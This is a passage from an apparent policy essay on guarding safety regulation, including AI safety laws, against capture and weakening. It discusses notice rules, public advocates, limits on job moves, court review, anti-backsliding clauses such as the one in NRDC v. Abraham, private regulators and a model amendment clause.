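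A law can reduce the delay caused by notice requirements by making rules easier to tighten than to weaken. An agency could tighten a rule immediately in an emergency and take comments afterwards, but would have to give notice before weakening one. Two weeks' notice might be enough for a small change.

The law would also need to stop an agency from splitting a large change into small ones, like the six ten-day amendments in the solvent example. Measuring each change against the original rule instead of the latest version would prevent this.

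The larger gap in American AI laws concerns companies' own safety frameworks, because a developer can publish a change up to 30 days after making it. Legislators could require developers to give 30 days' notice before relying on a weaker promise, and let them strengthen their frameworks at any time. Developers would object that some changes are hard to classify, such as replacing an old test with a new one. They could publish those changes in advance too.

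### Public advocates

Notice does little good if nobody has time to respond. *Tripartism* (1991), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a way for regulators to cooperate with firms without being captured by them. A public interest group would get access to all the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the same right as the regulator to take firms to court. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that became too friendly with the industry could lose it.

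The third party matters because cooperation and capture can look alike from outside. A regulator who overlooks a small violation may serve the public if the company improves its safety system in return, but not if the regulator gets nothing. An advocate present at the negotiations can see which has happened. In the Australian state of Victoria, workers elect safety representatives who can issue a provisional notice requiring an employer to fix a hazard. If the employer disputes the notice, a government inspector decides.

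An advocate can fail by being too weak or too rigid. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a zealous group might block bargains that would benefit everyone. Daniel Schwarcz, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that programmes representing consumers before regulators work best when the representatives share a clear purpose and have expertise and public legitimacy. California's insurance law, for example, lets consumer groups challenge proposed rates and recover their reasonable costs, so they can take part without a rich donor.

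Several chapters of Moss and Carpenter's book discuss other ways to broaden the advice officials hear. James Kwak proposes academic advisory boards and an official "devil's advocate" inside the agency. Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from state and local officials could counterbalance those from business. Luigi Zingales cautions that industries can also influence academics, so their advice is not necessarily independent.

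For AI, a levy on the largest developers could pay for a public advocate with its own engineers. If those developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.01 percent levy would raise $10 million a year. The advocate would need access to confidential test results, so developers would have to be able to trust its staff with them. The legislature should set the levy by formula, because an advocate who has to ask for money every year can be denied it.

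### Limits on job moves

American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case, such as a contract or licence, that they handled in office. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. But the permanent ban generally does not cover work on general rules, so an official who drafted an amendment may later represent a firm that benefits from it. A stricter rule in banking bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from working for a bank they were recently in charge of supervising.

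These limits make it harder for a firm to reward leniency with a job, but they do not stop a former official from giving advice privately. Not every such job rewards leniency, since a firm may hire a strict official because that person knows the rules well.

Long bans would make it harder for governments to recruit AI staff, which they already struggle to do. Dickinson cites a 2025 GAO report that found "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and attributed it to uncompetitive pay. An AI law could instead bar departing officials for one year from working for any company whose waiver or amendment they handled, and require the government to pay their salaries for that year. If 20 officials on $200,000 left each year, this would cost $4 million a year. Nolan McCarty, another contributor to Moss and Carpenter's book, recommends government careers and training that depend less on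 the regulated industry. This would take longer, but it would address the staff shortage as well as the temptation to favor future employers.

### Courts that demand reasons

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. Carmakers could choose between airbags and seatbelts that fastened automatically. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In February 1981 a new Secretary of Transportation reopened the rule, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA then repealed it before the first cars had to comply.

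NHTSA said it had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule might save few lives and no longer justified its cost of about $1 billion.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), insurance companies successfully challenged the repeal of a car safety rule. Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that an agency must justify repealing a safety rule under the same legal test as adopting one. The carmakers had wanted judges to review the repeal more lightly, as they thought courts should review a decision not to regulate in the first place. White replied that any presumption in the law was "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record".

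NHTSA repealed the rule on the grounds that detachable belts did not work. It could have required airbags instead, which it still considered effective, but it did not discuss this option at all. NHTSA had also originally approved only belts that could not be detached, and had allowed the detachable kind later at a manufacturer's request. The weakness it cited for the repeal therefore came from its own concession to industry.

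All nine justices agreed about the airbags. A five-to-four majority also found that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The majority reasoned that, once reattached, an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it again, so people's inertia would favour using it. The dissenters thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about the belts.

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA rather than reinstating the rule. According to a Department of Justice brief, the Department of Transportation eventually issued a new requirement that carmakers had to begin phasing in from September 1986. The 1977 rule would have started with large cars of the 1982 model year, so winning the case brought the protection back about five years late.

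In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court clarified how much an agency must explain when it changes a policy. The FCC had begun to treat even a single swear word on television as potentially indecent, after years of tolerating isolated ones. The Court said that an agency must show it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons, but need not prove that the new reasons are better than the old ones. It may have to explain more if the change contradicts its earlier factual findings or harms people who relied on the old policy.

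A new administration can therefore weaken a rule because it values costs and safety differently, as long as it says so, but it will have more trouble ignoring what the agency has already found. Legislators and regulators can make a rule harder to weaken by recording detailed findings when they adopt it. If an AI agency has written that a certain test catches a certain danger, its later leaders will have to explain what has changed if they drop the test.

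A court can review a decision only after it is made, and only if someone with the right to sue brings a case, as Elizabeth Magill points out in Moss and Carpenter's book. Courts do not require a legislature to give adequate reasons, so this kind of review would not have helped with the 2018 banking law or New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act. It also does not apply to a developer that weakens its own framework, unless a statute requires the developer to give adequate reasons and lets someone challenge them.

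### Clauses that forbid weakening

An anti-backsliding clause goes further than a duty to give reasons, because it forbids the weaker rule however good the reasons are. The best-known American example protects the energy efficiency of household appliances. In 1987 Congress adopted a compromise between the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and appliance manufacturers. The law set efficiency standards and required the Department of Energy to review them periodically. The department could leave a standard alone or tighten it, but it could not "prescribe any amended standard" that allowed more energy use or less efficiency.

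The main test of the clause involved central air conditioners. Their rating, SEER, measures the cooling they provide per unit of electricity over a season. The minimum rating was about 10.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 January 2001 | The department publishes a new minimum of 13, which manufacturers must meet from January 2006 |
| 2 February 2001 | The new administration delays the rule's effective date without inviting comments |
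| 20 April 2001 | It suspends the rule indefinitely, again without comments, and announces a plan to lower the minimum to 12 |
| 23 May 2002 | It withdraws the 13 standard and adopts 12 |
| 13 January 2004 | A federal appeals court rules that the 12 standard is invalid |

Between the first and second delays, the manufacturers' trade association asked the department for a minimum of 12. Under the test in "Telling capture from correction", the change matches an industry request, but this does not show why officials agreed.

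An air conditioner that used 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year at a rating of 10 would use 2,500 at 12 and about 2,300 at 13. The replacement standard of 12 would still have been stricter than the standard of 10 that manufacturers were meeting at the time. It was weaker only than the standard of 13, which the department had published but manufacturers did not yet have to follow.

The case depended on when the clause began to apply. In its 2002 notice, the Department of Energy interpreted the clause as protecting a new standard only after the rule's effective date had passed and the department had finished any reconsideration. Because it had suspended that date, the department considered itself free to choose a lower standard.

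The Second Circuit rejected this reading in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). Congress had written the clause to limit the department's discretion, but the department's reading would have let it decide when the limit began. It could have avoided the clause forever by suspending each new standard or reconsidering it repeatedly. The court held that the clause applies as soon as the department publishes a final standard, and also found that the department had violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

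The stricter standard took effect in January 2006 and required a 30 percent increase in efficiency, according to *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps*. Courts have enforced other clauses against weakening existing protections. The D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court in Washington, found that EPA had violated one in the Clean Air Act when it removed a safeguard while moving to a new ozone standard.

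Later disputes over appliances show three ways around such a clause. The first is to create a new category, as the Department of Energy did in 2020 when it put dishwashers and laundry machines with short cycles into separate classes that had no standards. The next administration reversed this, but in 2024 the Fifth Circuit found the reversal arbitrary, partly because the department had not properly considered alternatives. The duty to give reasons can therefore protect a weaker rule as well as a stronger one.

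An agency can also try to repeal a standard without replacing it. In May 2025 the department proposed to repeal or loosen standards for many appliances, in some cases returning to the levels Congress set in the statute. The clause forbids a weaker "amended standard" but does not mention repeal, so the department has an argument that it lacked in *Abraham*. The argument is weak, because repeal can do more damage than the weakening that the clause forbids. Legislators could avoid the dispute by explicitly forbidding repeals, delays, waivers and new exempt classes in the clause.

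Finally, Congress can override its own clause. In May 2025 it used a fast-track resolution to cancel a new standard for tankless gas water heaters. The Congressional Review Act, which authorizes such resolutions, also restricts agencies in the opposite direction from the clause. After a cancellation, an agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

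Voters can sometimes limit how a legislature amends a law. In 2020, Californians approved a privacy law by ballot that legislators can amend only in ways that further its purpose. Few places give voters this option for AI, and it is risky to put technical detail in a law that legislators cannot easily change.

The EU AI Act already has a clause of this kind to protect its list of high-risk uses. Legislators could extend it to the computing threshold for general-purpose models by letting the Commission raise the threshold only if no equally dangerous model would fall outside the rules.

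### Rules that adjust themselves

One way to reduce how often anyone has to reopen a rule is to tie its thresholds or fines to a published formula, such as one based on inflation. A 2015 law requires American agencies to adjust their civil fines for inflation every year. California's maximum fine for frontier developers, however, is a fixed dollar amount. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 million will be worth about $744,000 in today's money after ten years.

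Indexing a threshold only helps if the index follows the right quantity. If legislators tied the $500 million revenue threshold for AI developers to the industry's total revenue, and that revenue doubled every year, the threshold would reach $4 billion after three years. A company with $3 billion in revenue would then escape the main duties, although its models might be more dangerous than any that exist now.

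Thresholds based on computing power let capable models through as methods improve. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that thresholds designed before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed some of them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate frontier companies, including all their models and internal practices, instead of individual models. This leaves less to adjust in later revisions, but somebody still has to decide which companies count as frontier companies.

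If officials do not renew an expiring waiver, the safety rule applies again. Under Romano's proposal for crisis laws, by contrast, the protection itself ends unless legislators renew it. An AI law should also limit a waiver's total length, including renewals, so that officials cannot keep extending it as the president can with the air-toxics exemptions.

Automatic tightening strengthens safety rules after an accident, while attention is high, without relying on legislators to act in time. Similarly, the Clean Air Act requires states with polluted areas to prepare extra measures that take effect without further action if an area misses its deadline. After a serious incident, an AI law could require every developer of models similar to the one involved to repeat certain security tests within 30 days. The requirement would end after six months unless the agency kept it, so an unusual accident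 would not leave a permanent burden.

If reporting an incident leads to extra duties, developers may hide incidents to avoid them. Suppose the duties cost *c* and the authorities discover a hidden incident with probability *p*, in which case the developer pays a fine *F* as well as the cost of the duties. Reporting is cheaper if *c* < *p*(*F* + *c*), which means that *F* must exceed *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If the duties cost $20 million and the chance of discovery is one in four, the fine would have to be more than $60 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be far too low.

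Independent investigators could make capture more likely to be discovered. Shapiro proposes a commission modelled on the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but does not issue fines. The commission would investigate whether capture or a lack of resources had contributed to regulatory failures. Its reports could also build support for reform, though they would come after the harm.

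### The danger of locking in mistakes

The air-conditioner case also produced the main objection to one-way rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, argued in its *Amicus Brief in NRDC vs Spencer Abraham* that the department had rushed out the 13 SEER standard in the last days of an administration, with too little input from consumers. On this view, enforcing the clause would stop the department from correcting a rushed standard. According to Supply House Times' *Air conditioner standard set at 13 SEER*, the manufacturers' association argued that in too many states the energy savings would not cover the higher price. It said people would keep old, wasteful machines, and some poor or elderly people might go without cooling.

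The Second Circuit answered that anyone harmed by a standard could challenge it in court within 60 days. That works for a standard with no proper evidence behind it, but not for one that seemed reasonable until experience proved it wrong.

A one-way rule can even discourage regulators from acting. Consider a hypothetical AI rule with a 60 percent chance of doing $100 million of net good and a 40 percent chance of doing $200 million of net harm. If the agency can never relax the rule, the expected result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, a loss of $20 million, so the agency should not adopt it. If the agency can repeal a bad rule after a trial, limiting the harm to $20 million, the expected result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20, a gain of $52 million. This objection is especially strong for AI, where nobody can be confident that the first version of a rule is right.

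The best reply is that a law can fix the level of protection and leave the methods open. The car-restraint rule that followed *State Farm* did this. According to another brief by the Department of Justice, manufacturers had to provide passive protection in the front seats but could choose automatic belts, airbags or a new technology. In the solvent example, the law could allow no more than one faulty gas detector in 100. Operators who proved that they could meet this limit by testing every 90 days instead of every 30 could then do so without weakening the protection.

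Setting a fixed safety level is harder for AI because there is no agreed measure of a model's safety. A legislature could write a general standard, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make biological weapons. But experts would have to decide what "high confidence" means, and companies could lobby them. A fixed level therefore works best for things that people can count, such as how often monitoring software misses a planted violation.

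The level a rule sets may also turn out to be wrong. The law could let the agency lower it at any time but make lowering it harder than raising it, for instance by requiring an independent panel to find that the original evidence was mistaken. This would be safer than letting the agency correct a new rule freely for its first year, which would fix drafting errors but also open the rule to lobbying before the compliance deadline, when firms have the most to gain from weakening it.

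### Regulating less, or through private regulators

Some people conclude from the evidence on capture that governments should write fewer special rules. Dickinson describes how California rushed through its 2018 privacy law to head off a ballot measure that a property developer had funded. Legislators relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders, and the law had vague definitions and exceptions. Large companies could also absorb the costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson therefore prefers general law, which no single industry wrote.

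General law is harder for one industry to capture, and judges can adapt it to new facts. But it mostly applies after someone has been harmed. A company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. Legislators can also weaken general law by granting an industry immunity. Repealing safety rules would not fix corrosive capture, because it would give the firms what they wanted.

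Another proposal keeps the regulation but makes regulators compete. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each private regulator would develop its own methods for achieving them, and could lose its licence if it failed. Companies could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency but not on the level of safety.

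Hadfield and Clark think competing private regulators would attract engineers and investment that governments cannot. Officials would also have an easier job, because they might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose one that cheated.

Licensing private regulators to oversee AI companies carries risks. A private regulator may be lenient to please its customers, as credit rating agencies were before 2008, when governments had no formal oversight of them. Boeing's delegated certification failed partly because the FAA had too little money to supervise it. The government would still need its own technical experts and the will to revoke a licence. If only two or three companies make a certain kind of AI, they may not provide enough business for several regulators.

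That last problem is serious for frontier AI. With six developers and three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by offending one of them. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing oversight between public agencies makes secret deals harder, because each official knows and controls less. But McCarty's analysis, as Moss and Carpenter read it, suggests that in a complicated industry the division may leave each agency with too little expertise and, like the private regulators, more dependent on the firms.

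Ball's version is voluntary. Developers could choose a private body, authorised by the government, to certify that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users misusing their models. This gives companies a reason to join without a long fight over mandatory rules. But the protection also removes part of the general law that Dickinson relies on, so a lax private body would leave victims with neither strict oversight nor a claim against the developer. Making the protection depend on regular government checks of the private body would reduce that risk.

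### A model amendment clause

An AI safety law could combine several of these measures in one section on how its requirements may be changed. The text below is an invented example, and its numbers are placeholders. A later legislature could still repeal the section, but only by a public vote.

An AI safety law could define a weakening as any change that lowers the level of protection stated in the law's schedule, including a repeal, delay, waiver or new exempt class. The agency would have to measure the combined effect of all changes since the law took effect. At least 30 days before making a change, it would have to publish the wording, its reasons, the expected effect on both costs and risks, and the name and request of anyone who asked for the change. In an emergency, it could strengthen a requirement immediately and take comments afterwards. The agency could accept any method that gives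 at least equal protection, but it could lower the level only if an independent panel found, in a public report, that the evidence for that level was mistaken. A waiver would end after 12 months, and the agency could renew it once, on new evidence. Developers would have to publish any weaker commitment, with reasons, 30 days before relying on it. After a serious incident, every developer of a comparable model would have to repeat the tests in the schedule within 30 days. A public advocate could see all information that the agency holds under the law and could ask a court to enforce these rules.
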